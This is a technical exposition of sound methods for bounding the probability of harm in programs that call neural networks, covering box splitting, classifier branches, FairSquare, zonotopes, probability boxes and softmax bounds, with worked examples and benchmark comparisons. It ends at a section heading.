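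Sampling has three weaknesses that a sound bound avoids. First, its confidence level assumes a single test. If a developer tries a hundred versions of a system, each with a true harm probability of just over one in a million, about five of them will pass the three-million-run test, and the developer may deploy one of those. Second, conditioning increases the number of runs needed. If a program discards all but one run in a thousand, three million accepted runs require three billion attempts, and if it weights runs by a density instead, the simple formula no longer applies. Third, sampling can never show that harm is impossible. If the threshold in the example were 3 instead of 1, linear bound propagation on the whole square would give y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3 and prove in one pass that the probability of harm is zero, whereas three million samples could not rule out a probability of one in a million.

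The two approaches can be combined. Suppose box splitting has proved that boxes holding 99.8% of the probability are safe, leaving 0.2% undecided. The probability of harm is then below one in a million if fewer than one in 2,000 runs from the undecided boxes are harmful. About 6,000 safe runs sampled from those boxes establish this with 95% confidence. Sampling from the whole input space would take three million safe runs.

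## Programs that branch on a classifier's decision

In many programs the network's output is not yet the outcome. A classifier returns a label, the label selects a branch, and harm may follow on either branch, with different probabilities. The two-unit example needs only a small change to show this. Suppose that y > 1 stands for the label "road clear", after which a car keeps its speed, and that the car brakes otherwise:

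```
x1 = sample uniform(-1, 1)
x2 = sample uniform(-1, 1)
y  = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 - x2)
if y > 1:  harm = true with probability 0.2
else:      harm = true with probability 0.01
```

The label is "road clear" with probability 5/16, so the probability of harm is 5/16 × 0.2 + 11/16 × 0.01, or about 0.069.

### Boxes that follow both arms

Every run from a box takes the first arm if the bounds show that y is always above 1, and the second if they show that y never exceeds 1. On an undecided box, the analysis has to follow both arms. Because the bounds don't show how the box divides between them, the analysis can only conclude that the probability of harm on the box lies between 0.01 and 0.2.

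After 11 boxes, the box-splitting algorithm had placed 0.25 of the probability above the threshold and 0.5 below it, with 0.25 undecided. The bounds on harm are then

```
lower = 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0575
upper = 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.2  = 0.105
```

The final interval is 0.0475 wide, which is the undecided mass, 0.25, multiplied by the difference between the two arms' probabilities of harm, 0.19. If braking left a 0.19 probability of harm instead of 0.01, the same loose analysis of the network would give an interval only 0.0025 wide. If one arm were always harmful and the other never, the interval would be as wide as the undecided mass, 0.25.

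This calculation requires comparing the two arms on each box. GuBPI's rule counts neither arm of an undecided box towards the lower bound and both towards the upper. Here it gives 0.055 to 0.1075, which is only slightly worse. But if each arm had a 0.2 probability of harm, the overall probability would be 0.2 whatever the classifier did, and GuBPI's rule would still give 0.15 to 0.25.

A classifier with more than two labels computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. To determine which label the classifier returns on a box, an analysis should bound the differences between scores, because bounding each score separately loses the correlation between them. If more than one label remains possible, the analysis follows only the branches for those labels.

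### How many boxes the boundary needs

Suppose a program makes d uniform draws between 0 and 1 and passes them to a classifier. The inputs at which the label changes form a surface with d − 1 dimensions, such as a curve in a square or a sheet in a cube. If the boxes on this surface have sides of length h, there are about S/h^(d−1) of them, where S depends on the size and tilt of the surface. Each has probability h^d. If N is the number of boxes on the surface and e the undecided mass, then

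```
N ≈ S / h^(d−1)
e ≈ N × h^d = S × h

so  h ≈ e / S   and   N ≈ S^d / e^(d−1)
```

The number of boxes therefore grows like (1/e)^(d−1), and halving the undecided mass takes 2^(d−1) times as many. Counting the boxes that the algorithm has already settled does not change this rate when d is 2 or more, because the number of boxes produced grows geometrically with each round of halving. A uniform grid needs 1/h^d boxes, so splitting only at the boundary saves a factor of 1/e for any number of inputs.

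The example has two draws, so its number of boundary boxes should grow like 1/e. With exact output ranges, a grid with n slices per draw leaves n/2 of its n² boxes undecided (if n is a multiple of 4). An undecided mass of 0.001 requires 500 slices per draw, which leave 250 of the grid's 250,000 boxes undecided. With five draws, ignoring the factor S, an undecided mass of 0.01 requires about 100 million boundary boxes, and 0.001 requires about a trillion.

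With five inputs, each time the gap is halved, the number of boxes should grow 16-fold. Running time grew by a similar factor, about 20, on two of the three ACAS Xu networks that Boetius and colleagues tested, but the gap for the third narrowed much faster.

Some boundaries need fewer boxes. Where the boundary runs parallel to a side of the boxes, as it does along x1 = 1/2 in the example, a single cut can settle the label on both sides. Inputs that do not affect the label do not count towards d. Integrating the linear bounds over each box, as PROVEN does over the whole input space, also helps once the boxes are so small that the network is affine on most of them. Only boxes where the boundary meets a change of slope then remain uncertain, so e shrinks like h² and the exponent falls from d − 1 to (d − 1)/2. This requires an integral over a slanted piece of every boundary box.

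Similar arms also reduce the number of boxes needed. In the car example, the undecided mass can be as large as w/0.19 for a final interval of width w. With five inputs, reaching that mass takes about 770 times fewer boxes than reaching a mass of w.

### Several classifiers in one program

A program that calls ten classifiers with two labels each has up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of labels, each a separate path. With five labels each, there are almost ten million. This path explosion limits GuBPI, but splitting the inputs into boxes reduces it, because only labels that are undecided on a box create extra paths. With two labels per classifier, a box on which nine of the ten labels are certain has two paths.

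If all the classifiers receive the same draws, the probability that at least one label is undecided is at most the sum of the classifiers' undecided masses. If each classifier receives fresh draws, their input dimensions add, so three classifiers with two draws each give a six-dimensional input space, and the number of boxes grows like (1/e)⁵.

When the draws are independent and no classifier's input depends on an earlier label, one can bound each classifier separately and multiply the bounds. The boxes stay two-dimensional, but the relative errors multiply too. If harm requires ten independent copies of the example's network all to return "road clear", and the bounds for each are 0.25 and 0.5, the bounds for all ten are about 0.000001 and 0.001. The true probability is about 0.000009, so the upper bound is about 110 times too high, compared with 1.6 times for a single classifier.

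An analysis can also merge the two arms after a branch and continue with one range that covers both results. This stops the paths from multiplying but loses information. If one arm sets a car's speed to 0 and the other to 50, the merged range includes every speed in between. A second classifier may perform poorly at 30, even though no run produces that speed.

### FairSquare

Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Program Bias*, analysed programs with branches both before and inside the decision. Their tool, FairSquare, takes a population program, which draws a random person, and a decision program, which decides whether to hire that person or pay them a high salary. The decision program may be a small neural network. FairSquare checks whether the decision favours one group over another.

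In Albarghouthi and colleagues' introductory example, the population program draws a number for ethnicity, a college rank (lower is better) and years of experience. If the ethnicity number is above 10, the person belongs to a minority and the program adds 5 to the college rank. The decision program hires anyone whose rank is at most 5 or whose experience minus rank is above −5. It never reads the ethnicity number, but FairSquare proved that the minority's hiring rate was less than 0.9 times that of everyone else. After the researchers changed the rule to multiply experience by 5, FairSquare proved that the ratio was above 0.9.

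FairSquare translates both programs into one logical formula whose solutions are the draws that lead to a given outcome. It then uses an SMT solver, software that searches for solutions to logical and arithmetic constraints, to find a box in which every point is a solution. It adds the probability of that box to a lower bound, excludes the box from the formula and repeats the search. The same procedure for the opposite outcome gives an upper bound. To direct the solver towards probable boxes, FairSquare approximates each density by a step function. The approximation affects only the order of the search, so the bounds remain sound.

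The solver handles the branches and the network together, so it loses no correlation between them. A box that lies entirely on one side of the boundary always counts as decided, whereas interval or linear bounds can leave such a box undecided. The disadvantage is the time each query takes.

The tests used 13 decision programs trained on income data, each with three population programs. The most complicated population program draws a person's sex, then draws a capital gain from a distribution that depends on sex. The distributions for age, education and capital loss depend on sex and on whether the gain is below a threshold. If the age is lower than the education value, the program raises the age to that value.

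FairSquare solved 32 of the 39 problems within its time limits of 15 minutes for preparing the formula and 15 for the search. The shape of the decision boundary mattered more than the size of the program. A decision tree with 16 conditions took less than a minute with every population program, because each condition compares one variable with a constant, and boxes fit such boundaries exactly. FairSquare failed on all three population programs when the classifier was a network with three inputs and two hidden units. With the simplest population program, it could only place the fairness ratio between 0.03 and 674.7. Every decision program is fair for that population, as Albarghouthi and colleagues point out, because its variables are independent. The ratio combines four probabilities by multiplication and division, so an uncertain denominator can make the upper bound very large.

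The slow queries seem to be the main reason for this failure. With the second population program, FairSquare made only 34 solver calls for the same network before time ran out, and these had to cover eight quantities (the four probabilities and their complements). That many calls can produce only a few boxes, even in three dimensions.

Boetius and colleagues later ran their box-splitting algorithm and FairSquare on the benchmark's three networks, using the same desktop computer. Their algorithm solved four more problems within 15 minutes. On the problems that both tools solved, its median time was 4 seconds, compared with 44 for FairSquare, and its longest was 17 seconds, compared with 657. The algorithm uses linear bounds, which may fail to decide a box that a solver would decide, but it can check many boxes in the time a solver takes to answer one query. The benchmark is very easy by current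 standards, with two or three inputs and at most two hidden units.

Sampling scales much further. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VeriFair, which runs the population program and the classifier repeatedly and stops once it has enough evidence. An ordinary confidence bound assumes a sample size chosen in advance, so VeriFair uses an inequality that holds for all sample sizes at once. It was faster than FairSquare on each of the 12 largest problems in FairSquare's benchmark. It also reached a verdict on a sketch classifier with about 16 million parameters in 697 seconds, with an error probability of at most one in ten billion. Because the verdict could still be wrong, this is not a sound bound, but that chance is negligible compared with the uncertainty about whether the population program describes the real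 population.

### Cutting along the boundary

Better placed cuts can reduce the number of boxes needed to reach a given undecided mass. The algorithm in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (April 2026) fits its regression trees mainly to samples near the boundary. If an undecided box yields both safe and unsafe outputs, the algorithm discards most samples whose outputs are far from the threshold. It also penalises cuts across short sides.

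The main test bounded the probability that ACAS Xu networks, given normally distributed inputs, avoid the advice "clear of conflict" in situations where it would be unsafe. On network 1-6, the new method narrowed the gap between its bounds to 0.015 in 47 seconds. ProbStar, the probabilistic-star method used by StarV, left a gap of 0.063 after 316 seconds. The new method ran on a graphics processor and ProbStar on an ordinary processor, but the new method was also much faster without parallel computing.

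The new method's settings came from a search over 250 configurations on this same network, so the other eight networks are a fairer test. On those, its gaps were 0.027 to 0.076, compared with 0.046 to 0.120 for ProbStar, and it had the narrower gap and the higher lower bound on safety every time. The lower bound matters most for limiting the probability of harm. But ProbStar had the tighter upper bound on eight of the nine networks. On network 1-6, ProbStar's bounds put the probability of an unsafe outcome at 0.28% or more, while the new method's upper bound on safety was 1.000000. If both results are sound, the probability of safety lies between 0.985 and 0.997, a narrower interval than either method found.

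Plain box splitting, which halves the longest side each time, did not finish on any of the nine networks within two hours. The paper gives no bounds for those runs, although the algorithm always has a valid interval. The paper does compare bounds on versions of the networks with tanh units. For network 1-6, plain splitting had a gap of 0.060 after 30 minutes, while the new method reached 0.018 in under five minutes. Boetius and colleagues found a faster cutting rule than halving the longest side, so the comparison probably understates what box splitting can do.

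The rocket-landing controllers have nine inputs, including position, speed, tilt and the previous commands. The tests concerned how likely each of two controllers is to respond correctly when the rocket tilts to one side. The times are for runs without parallel computing.

| Controller and tilt | Gap, regression trees | Time | Gap, ProbStar | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, right | 0.65 | 172 s | 0.72 | 418 s |
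| First, left | 0.26 | 85 s | 0.83 | 598 s |
| Second, right | 0.23 | 71 s | 0.55 | 438 s |
| Second, left | 0.08 | 23 s | 0.36 | 320 s |

Both methods stopped refining regions with a probability below 0.001. This cut-off is a hundred times the one in the ACAS Xu test, and it partly explains the wide gaps and short times. If the results of a program's two branches differ by 0.19, as in the car example, a gap of 0.65 between the bounds on the classifier's decision would widen the final interval by 0.12, and a gap of 0.015 would widen it by 0.003.

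Regression trees can reduce the constant in the growth law, but not the exponent when the boundary is slanted in every input. With nine inputs, halving a gap still takes about 256 times as many boxes. The paper acknowledges this worst case and reports that some boxes barely touch the boundary but need many cuts to separate the small part that crosses it. It proposes shrinking such boxes directly, or replacing boxes with shapes that can follow a curved boundary.

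## Network outputs that return to the program's state

A classifier's label only selects a branch. Many networks return a number instead, and the program goes on calculating with it, often together with the inputs that produced it. Suppose that x1 is a car's distance to the right of a lane line, that x2 is a disturbance in a sensor, and that the network decides how far the car steers back to the left:

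```
x1 = sample uniform(-1, 1)
x2 = sample uniform(-1, 1)
y  = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 - x2)
s  = x1 - y/2
harmful if s > 0
```

The variable s is the car's position after steering. It is never positive, because y is always at least 2·x1. The probability of harm is exactly 0, but some sound methods cannot bring their upper bound below 1/4.

### The network as one primitive operation

An interval run needs an interval version of each primitive operation, such as addition or a logarithm, that takes a range for each input and returns a range containing every possible result. Beutner and colleagues require only this for soundness, so the analysis can treat a whole network as a single operation. For each box of draws, a tool such as α,β-CROWN computes a range for y, and the interval run continues with that range.

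The soundness proof then works as before, but it needs a correct range for every box. If a sampling method gave ranges that were each correct with 99% confidence, about 100 of 10,000 boxes could have wrong ranges.

If the network is treated as one operation with an exact range, the condition y > 1 uses each draw only once, as the completeness theorem requires, so the bounds on that event converge. The expression x1 − y/2 breaks this rule because it uses x1 twice, once directly and once inside y.

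### An error that no grid removes

On the box where x1 lies between 0.5 and 0.6 and x2 between 0 and 0.1, the exact range of y is 1 to 1.2. Subtracting half of this range from the range of x1 gives −0.1 to 0.1 for s, although s is zero everywhere on the box. The upper bound of 0.1 combines the largest x1 with the smallest y/2, which occurs at the smallest x1.

The same thing happens on every box that overlaps the region where both units are on. If x1 runs from a to b on a box inside the region, y runs from 2a to 2b, and the upper bound on s is b − a, which is positive however thin the box is. The region has probability 1/4, so the upper bound on the probability of harm cannot fall below 1/4. With 20 slices per draw the bound is 0.32, and with 100 it is 0.265.

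The bounds on the event y > 1 converged because the undecided boxes gathered around a line. Here they don't converge, because s equals the threshold on a quarter of the square and the loss of correlation leaves that whole quarter undecided. The program that branches on s − s fails for the same reason.

If harm is instead defined as s exceeding some small positive e, slices of x1 no wider than e are enough to prove that harm is impossible. With e = 0.01, that takes 200 slices of x1 and no cuts to x2. This program needs unusually few boxes. If a program adds up d draws and subtracts a network's output that equals the same sum, the error on a box with sides of length h is d·h, so every draw needs 2d/e slices. With e = 0.01, two draws require 160,000 boxes and five draws require 10¹⁵.

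Programs with this structure are common because a controller is supposed to respond to the state it changes. An analysis that treats the correction and the position separately cannot show that the correction works. If the program feeds s back into the network at the next time step, the error also carries into the next range.

### Linear forms and a single graph

Returning only a range discards information that linear bound propagation has already computed. On a box where both units are on, the method derives y = 2·x1 before it substitutes the box's endpoints. If it returns this formula instead, the program can compute s = x1 − x1 = 0, and the error disappears.

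On other boxes, the network analysis returns a lower bound L and an upper bound U on y, both linear functions of the draws. The upper bound on s subtracts half of L, because y has a negative weight in s. For a program with d draws, each quantity then needs 2(d + 1) numbers instead of two, or 12 when there are five draws. Additions and multiplications by constants lose no precision, but a product of two uncertain quantities needs new linear bounds, which are looser.

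A pair of bounding functions also loses information. On the whole square, slopes of 1 for the lower lines give L = 2·x1 and U = x1 + 2. If the program later computes y − y, the pair only shows that the result lies between −3 and 3.

Bounding the program and the network together avoids this. One writes both as a single graph of operations and propagates linear bounds backwards from the program's result. Boetius and colleagues prove by induction that this is sound. The proof covers any sequence of affine operations and ReLUs. It makes no difference whether an affine operation came from the network or from the program, so the last line of the car program is simply one more layer:

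```
s = x1 - (1/2)·ReLU(x1 + x2) - (1/2)·ReLU(x1 - x2)
  ≤ x1 - (a/2)·(x1 + x2) - (a/2)·(x1 - x2)
  = (1 - a)·x1
```

Here a, the slope of the lower lines, can be any number from 0 to 1. With a = 0, the bound on s over the whole square is 1. With a = 1, it is 0, which proves in one pass that harm is impossible. A search over slopes, as in α-CROWN, would find this value.

The graph needs an extra connection that carries x1 past the network. If a verifier accepts only plain layers, one can add a unit that computes ReLU(x1 + 1), which is always active, and subtract 1 afterwards.

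The verifier must handle every operation in the program as well as the network. Each random draw made after the network call becomes another input of the graph, which adds a dimension to the space the verifier may need to split. An if-statement produces a jump, which linear functions bound poorly, so the verifier has to split on the condition, as it would on a ReLU, or build one graph for each path. If the program calls the network many times, the graph contains a copy of all the network's units for each call.

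### Zonotopes

Zonotopes let an analysis move forwards through the program while keeping most of the correlation. Each quantity is a constant plus a weighted sum of shared symbols ε1, ε2 and so on, each between −1 and 1. The set of values that several quantities can take together is a zonotope, a symmetric shape with flat sides. In the car program, x1 is ε1 and x2 is ε2.

*Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, a set of seminar slides by Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda, gives an example of how boxes lose precision. If x1 lies between −2 and 2 and x2 between −1 and 1, then x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 both lie between −3 and 3, so the box for the pair has an area of 36. The pairs that can occur form a parallelogram with an area of 16. The extra area is an instance of the wrapping effect. A zonotope represents the parallelogram exactly, because an affine step only changes the weights of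 the symbols.

A ReLU whose input z can be negative or positive needs a new symbol for its error. If z lies between l and u, the rule is

```
ReLU(z) = λ·z + c + c·ε_new,    λ = u/(u − l),    c = −λ·l/2
```

On the whole square, both units have inputs between −2 and 2, so λ and c are both 1/2. Collecting terms gives

```
y = 1 + ε1 + ε3/2 + ε4/2
s = −1/2 + ε1/2 − ε3/4 − ε4/4
```

This puts s between −1.5 and 0.5. Using only the exact range of y, 0 to 2, would put s between −2 and 1. On a box where both units stay on, there are no new symbols and s is exactly zero.

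Only the boxes that the lines x2 = x1 and x2 = −x1 cross at positive x1 remain undecided. The upper bounds on the probability of harm, calculated by hand, are:

| Slices per draw | Exact range of y | Zonotopes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.265 | 0.01 |

The zonotope bound converges to the true value of 0, while the other stops at 0.25. Linear bounds with a slope of 1 need no slices here because their lower line can be set independently of the upper one, whereas the zonotope rule uses two parallel lines. The advantage of the zonotope rule is that later steps share the error symbols, so y − y is exactly zero.

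Each undecided unit adds one new symbol. A network with 300 undecided units may therefore add 300 weights to every quantity, and these remain as the program continues. Tools can merge symbols to save memory, but the analysis may then lose the correlation between quantities that shared a symbol.

Goubault and colleagues also used zonotopes on the ACAS Xu networks, with independent normal inputs truncated to bounded ranges. They cut the five inputs into 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 pieces and propagated one zonotope for each of the 600,000 combinations. They bounded the probability that "clear of conflict" gets the highest of the network's five scores, which makes it the least preferred advice because the network recommends the advice with the lowest score. For network 1-6, the method took 46 seconds to put this probability between 0 and 0.020. They quote ProbStar's approximate mode as taking 207 seconds,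 on a different computer, to give an upper bound of 0.053. The zonotope method gave the smaller upper bound on five of the nine networks tested, but ProbStar gave the higher lower bound on all nine. ProbStar also tracks the original draws, but as *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* notes, it is limited to ReLU networks.

### Taylor models

A Taylor model replaces the linear form with a polynomial in the draws, plus an interval that contains the remaining error. This helps when the program multiplies uncertain quantities. For example, if the program computes x1·y, the result is 2·x1² where both units are on. On a box of width h, two parallel lines enclose this curve with a gap of h²/2, but a degree-two Taylor model represents it exactly.

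Polynomials also reduce the error at a ReLU's kink. For z between −1 and 1, the zonotope rule leaves a band of width 1/2 around ReLU(z), while the polynomial (z + z²)/2 leaves a band of only 1/8, since

```
(z + z²)/2  ≤  ReLU(z)  ≤  (z + z²)/2 + 1/8
```

Raising the degree further brings slow progress, because no polynomial has a kink. Taylor models therefore suit smooth activation functions such as tanh better.

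The number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of draws. A polynomial of degree four has up to 126 terms with five draws and 10,626 with twenty. Multiplying polynomials raises the degree, so a tool has to move the highest-degree terms into the error interval. Bounding the polynomial's range at the end can lose correlation again. For x between 0 and 1, x − x² lies between 0 and 0.25, but bounding the two terms separately gives −1 to 1.

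### When only the distributions are known

An analysis can also return a distribution for y instead of a range on each box. Kofnov and colleagues compute bounds that describe the output at every threshold. Without the inputs, these bounds are not enough for a program that combines y with x1, because the result depends on how the two vary together.

Consider two events with a probability of 0.1 each. If they are independent, the probability that both happen is 0.01. If one always accompanies the other, it is 0.1, and if they exclude each other, it is 0. Without knowledge of the dependence, the only sound answer is the interval from 0 to 0.1. For events with probabilities p and q, the general rules are the Fréchet inequalities:

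```
max(0, p + q − 1)  ≤  P(both)    ≤  min(p, q)
max(p, q)          ≤  P(either)  ≤  min(1, p + q)
```

Suppose that the analysis of the car program knows the exact distributions of x1 and y but nothing about their dependence. Harm requires a positive x1, which has probability 1/2. Every such run is harmful under a joint distribution that pairs the positive values of x1 with the smallest values of y, so the upper bound is 1/2, twice the limit of the box method. Assuming that x1 and y are independent would give a probability of harm of 1/3, which is wrong because the true probability is 0.

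A probability box, or p-box, is a pair of functions that bound P(X ≤ x) from below and above for every x. It covers all distributions between the two, so it can describe uncertainty about which distribution is correct as well as randomness. In the earlier case, x1 is uniform from −1 up to a limit between 0.9 and 1.2, so the probability that x1 is at most 0.5 lies between 0.68 and 0.79. The p-box consists of such an interval at every point. It also admits distributions that are not uniform, so a bound based on it may be looser than one that uses the uniform shape.

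To calculate with a p-box, tools replace it with a list of intervals that each have a probability. For a uniform draw from −1 to 1, the list could be [−1, 0] and [0, 1] with probability 1/2 each. To add two independent quantities, tools add each interval in one list to each interval in the other and multiply their probabilities. If the dependence between the quantities is unknown, they use the Fréchet inequalities instead of multiplying. The list grows with each addition, so tools merge some of its entries.

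Goubault and colleagues test this on a network whose second output is the y of the running example, with x1 uniform from −2 to 2 and x2 uniform from −1 to 1. The exact probability that y is at least 2 is 1/4. The first method in the table treats the dependence between the two ReLU units as unknown. The second tracks the probability of each combination of intervals, and the third uses one zonotope for each pair of input intervals.

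| Intervals per input | Unknown dependence | Tracked dependence | Zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.35 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.05 to 0.52 | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.25 to 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 to 0.502 | 0.248 to 0.252 | 0.25 to 0.251 |

Without the dependence between the two units, using ten times as many intervals barely tightens the bounds, because the Fréchet inequalities limit them. For y to reach 2, at least one unit must return 1 or more. Each does so with probability 1/4, and the upper bound cannot fall below the sum of these probabilities, 1/2. The lower bound is about 0.062 because one unit reaches 2 with probability 1/16 and the other is never negative.

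Tracking the dependence can give looser bounds when the intervals are coarse. With normally distributed inputs and ten intervals per input, it gave bounds of 0 and 0.98, compared with 0 and 0.27 for unknown dependence. This is probably because its treatment of ReLU merges every interval that reaches zero or below into a single entry, a step Goubault and colleagues describe as very conservative. They add that the wrapping effect still loosens the method's intervals, increasingly so with depth, and that the method takes more computation than zonotopes. Its advantage is that it works directly with smooth activation functions. They applied it to networks with up to eight layers of sigmoid units that imitate the braking rules of European trains.

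### Partly known dependence

The inputs may depend on each other in ways that nobody has measured precisely. *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) describes this dependence with copulas. A copula C turns the separate distributions of two quantities into their joint distribution. If X is at most x with probability u, and Y is at most y with probability v, then both hold with probability C(u, v). If X and Y are independent, C(u, v) is u·v. An imprecise copula gives a lower and an upper bound on C.

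Suppose we know only that two quantities never depend on each other negatively, meaning that C(u, v) is at least u·v. The probability that both are in their lowest 10% then lies between 0.01 and 0.1. Without this knowledge, the lower bound would be 0 and the upper bound would still be 0.1. The upper bound is the one that matters if harm requires both quantities to be that low.

The probability of a rectangle of values is the sum of C at two opposite corners minus the sum of C at the other two. The paper's upper bound uses the upper function for the added terms and the lower function for the subtracted ones. This is sound but can be very loose. Under the assumption of no negative dependence, the bound is 0.5 on the probability that both quantities lie between their 40th and 50th percentiles. Each quantity lies in that range with probability at most 0.1, so a practical tool would have to cap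 the result.

Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues prove that they can carry these bounds soundly through each layer of a network. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of units per layer, and the lists of intervals also grow exponentially with each affine step. The paper leaves implementation and benchmarks to future work.

### Sampling from a probability box

Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, try to avoid the looseness of set-based methods by propagating individual points. A draw from a p-box gives an interval instead of a number. In the case where the upper limit of x1 is uncertain, the median of x1 lies between −0.05 and 0.1. A set-based method propagates that whole interval through the network, while a sampling method must choose points to represent it.

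Their theorem concerns coverings of the input p-box, which are sets of samples such that every part of the p-box is close to a sample. If the covering is dense enough, the propagated samples accurately represent the uncertainty of the output, and the paper bounds the error. The guarantee depends on the density of the covering and applies to feedforward ReLU networks without a surrounding program. A set-based bound, by contrast, is valid at any resolution, although it may be loose.

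In the car program, a covering of the inputs gives a certain bound on s. If each draw changes by at most 0.01, s also changes by at most 0.01, because the absolute values of its slopes in the two draws never add up to more than 1. A grid of 100 by 100 points with a spacing of 0.02 puts every input within 0.01 of a grid point in both draws. Running the program on these 10,000 points gives s ≤ 0 every time, which proves that s never exceeds 0.01. Each run uses the same x1 in the network and in the subtraction, so no correlation is lost. However, this covering cannot prove s ≤ 0 because of the 0.01 error margin, and with five draws the same spacing would require 10¹⁰ runs.

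Chwiałkowski and colleagues report that their approach is practical on ACAS Xu. It can verify networks by itself and partly measure how conservative the set-based p-box method is. Propagated samples are outputs that can occur, whereas the set-based bounds may include outputs that cannot. If the two results nearly agree, the set-based bounds are nearly tight. If they differ, either the set-based bounds are loose or the covering is too sparse to contain the extreme cases.

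## Discrete choices with softmax probabilities

A network can return a probability for each of several options, and the program then draws one option at random. For example, a driving policy might brake, swerve or keep its speed, with harm probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. The probability of each path through the program then depends on the network's output.

### Interval bounds

The network computes one real number per option, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits a, b and c into probabilities:

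```
P(brake) = e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a) + e^(c − a))
```

Raising an option's logit makes that option more likely and all others less likely. An option's probability is therefore largest when its own logit is at the top of its range and the other logits are at the bottom of theirs, and smallest when each is at the opposite end. Suppose that on some box of draws the logit for braking lies in [1, 2], the second logit lies in [0, 1], and the third is exactly 0. The largest probability of braking is then e²/(e² + 1 + 1), or 0.787.

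| Option | Logit | Probability | Harm if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1 to 2 | 0.422 to 0.787 | 0.01 |
| Swerve | 0 to 1 | 0.107 to 0.422 | 0.5 |
| Keep speed | 0 | 0.090 to 0.212 | 0.9 |

Multiplying each option's largest probability by its harm and adding the results bounds the total harm by 0.410. This bound is sound but loose, because the three largest probabilities add up to 1.42. If we require the probabilities to sum to one, the worst case gives 0.212 to keeping speed, the minimum of 0.422 to braking, and the remaining 0.366 to swerving, which lowers the bound to 0.378.

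That combination is still impossible. Keeping speed reaches 0.212 only when b is 0, and swerving then also has a probability of 0.212. To find the true maximum, we have to choose the logits jointly:

```
harm = (0.01·e^a + 0.5·e^b + 0.9·e^c) / (e^a + e^b + e^c)
```

This is a weighted average of the three harm probabilities. Raising a logit always moves the average towards that option's harm probability, so the maximum lies at a corner of the logits' ranges. With a = 1 and b = 0 the average is 0.302, and increasing b to 1 raises it to 0.355, the true maximum. The true minimum is 0.157.

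At the maximum, every option whose harm exceeds the average has its logit at its upper bound, and every option whose harm is below the average has its logit at its lower bound. So after sorting the n options by harm, one can find the maximum by checking at most n corners instead of all of them.

### Bounds that depend on the logits

The value 0.355 is exact only if the logits can vary independently within their ranges, but logits from one network usually depend on the same draws. Suppose two options have logits s + 1 and s, where s lies between 0 and 1. The first option always has probability 0.731, but separate ranges for the logits allow anything from 0.5 to 0.881. Bounding the difference between the logits directly gives 0.731 in this case, since softmax depends only on differences.

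In less simple cases, an analysis needs to bound the probability by functions of the logits. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) derive convex lower bounds and concave upper bounds in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*. Standard solvers can combine these bounds with linear constraints that describe the rest of the network, and reliably find the worst case of the combined problem.

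For two options, let d be the second logit minus the first, so that the first option's probability is p = 1/(1 + e^d). One construction replaces 1 + e^d with the straight line joining its end points. The line lies above the curve, so its reciprocal is a lower bound on p. A better construction uses the logarithm of p, which is concave and so lies above the straight line joining its end points. Exponentiating that line gives another lower bound. The upper bound uses the fact that, between any two points on its graph, the exponential function never rises above the straight line joining them.

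The table shows the bounds at d = 0 that the published formulas give for d between −2 and 2. The true probability at d = 0 is 0.5.

| Bound | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant interval | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Earlier linear bounds | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Convex, from the reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Convex, from the logarithm | 0.324 | 0.665 |

The earlier linear bounds replace both the exponential and the reciprocal with straight lines, and the two errors add up. Here the linear upper bound is looser than the constant one. Wei and colleagues prove that the logarithm-based upper bound is never looser than the reciprocal-based one. For the lower bounds, they prove this only for two options, and with more options either can be tighter.

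Convex bounds matter most when the softmax is inside the network, as in the attention layers of transformers. A plane tangent to a convex lower bound lies below it everywhere, so linear bound propagation can use it. On a medium-sized digit classifier with attention, 30% of 500 test images could be certified with the earlier linear bounds to keep their label when each pixel changed by up to 5/256. The best of the new bounds raised this to 71.6%. On a transformer that rates movie reviews, the gain was at most about two percentage points.

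### Two ways to handle the choice in a program

A program can make the random choice by drawing a hidden number u:

```
u = sample uniform(0, 1)
if u < P(brake):                  brake
else if u < P(brake) + P(swerve): swerve
else:                             keep speed
```

An analysis can split u into boxes, as it can any other draw. In the example, the car certainly brakes if u is below 0.422 and certainly keeps its speed if u is above 0.910. Between 0.422 and 0.787 it may brake or swerve, and between 0.788 and 0.910 it may swerve or keep its speed. These undecided strips have a total width of 0.487. Assuming the more harmful option on each strip gives an upper bound of 0.378. Requiring the probabilities to sum to one gives the same bound, because every value of u counts exactly once. GuBPI's rule counts each strip in full for both options and would give 0.442.

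The cuts have to fall in the right places, since ten equal slices of u give a bound of only 0.424. The order of the options also affects the bound. If the program tested for "keep speed" before "swerve", its distribution would be the same, but the bound would rise to 0.482, because keeping speed would then be possible for every u between 0.422 and 0.893. Listing the options in order of harm avoids this.

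Alternatively, the analysis can follow every option and multiply the weight of each path by that option's probability interval, as if the choice were a conditioning statement. This needs no cuts in u, but adding up the paths separately gives the loosest bound, 0.410. To reach 0.355, the analysis must keep the options together and maximise over the logits.

Both treatments take more computation than branching on a label. With a label, only boxes along a boundary stay undecided, so with d other draws, reaching a gap of e takes about (1/e)^(d−1) boxes. A probability varies inside every box, which raises the number to about (1/e)^d. Linear bounds on each probability reduce it to about (1/e)^(d/2), because their error on a box with sides of length h shrinks like h². For uniform draws, the average of a linear function over a box is its value at the centre, so the method needs no integrals over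 slanted pieces.

### Sequences of choices

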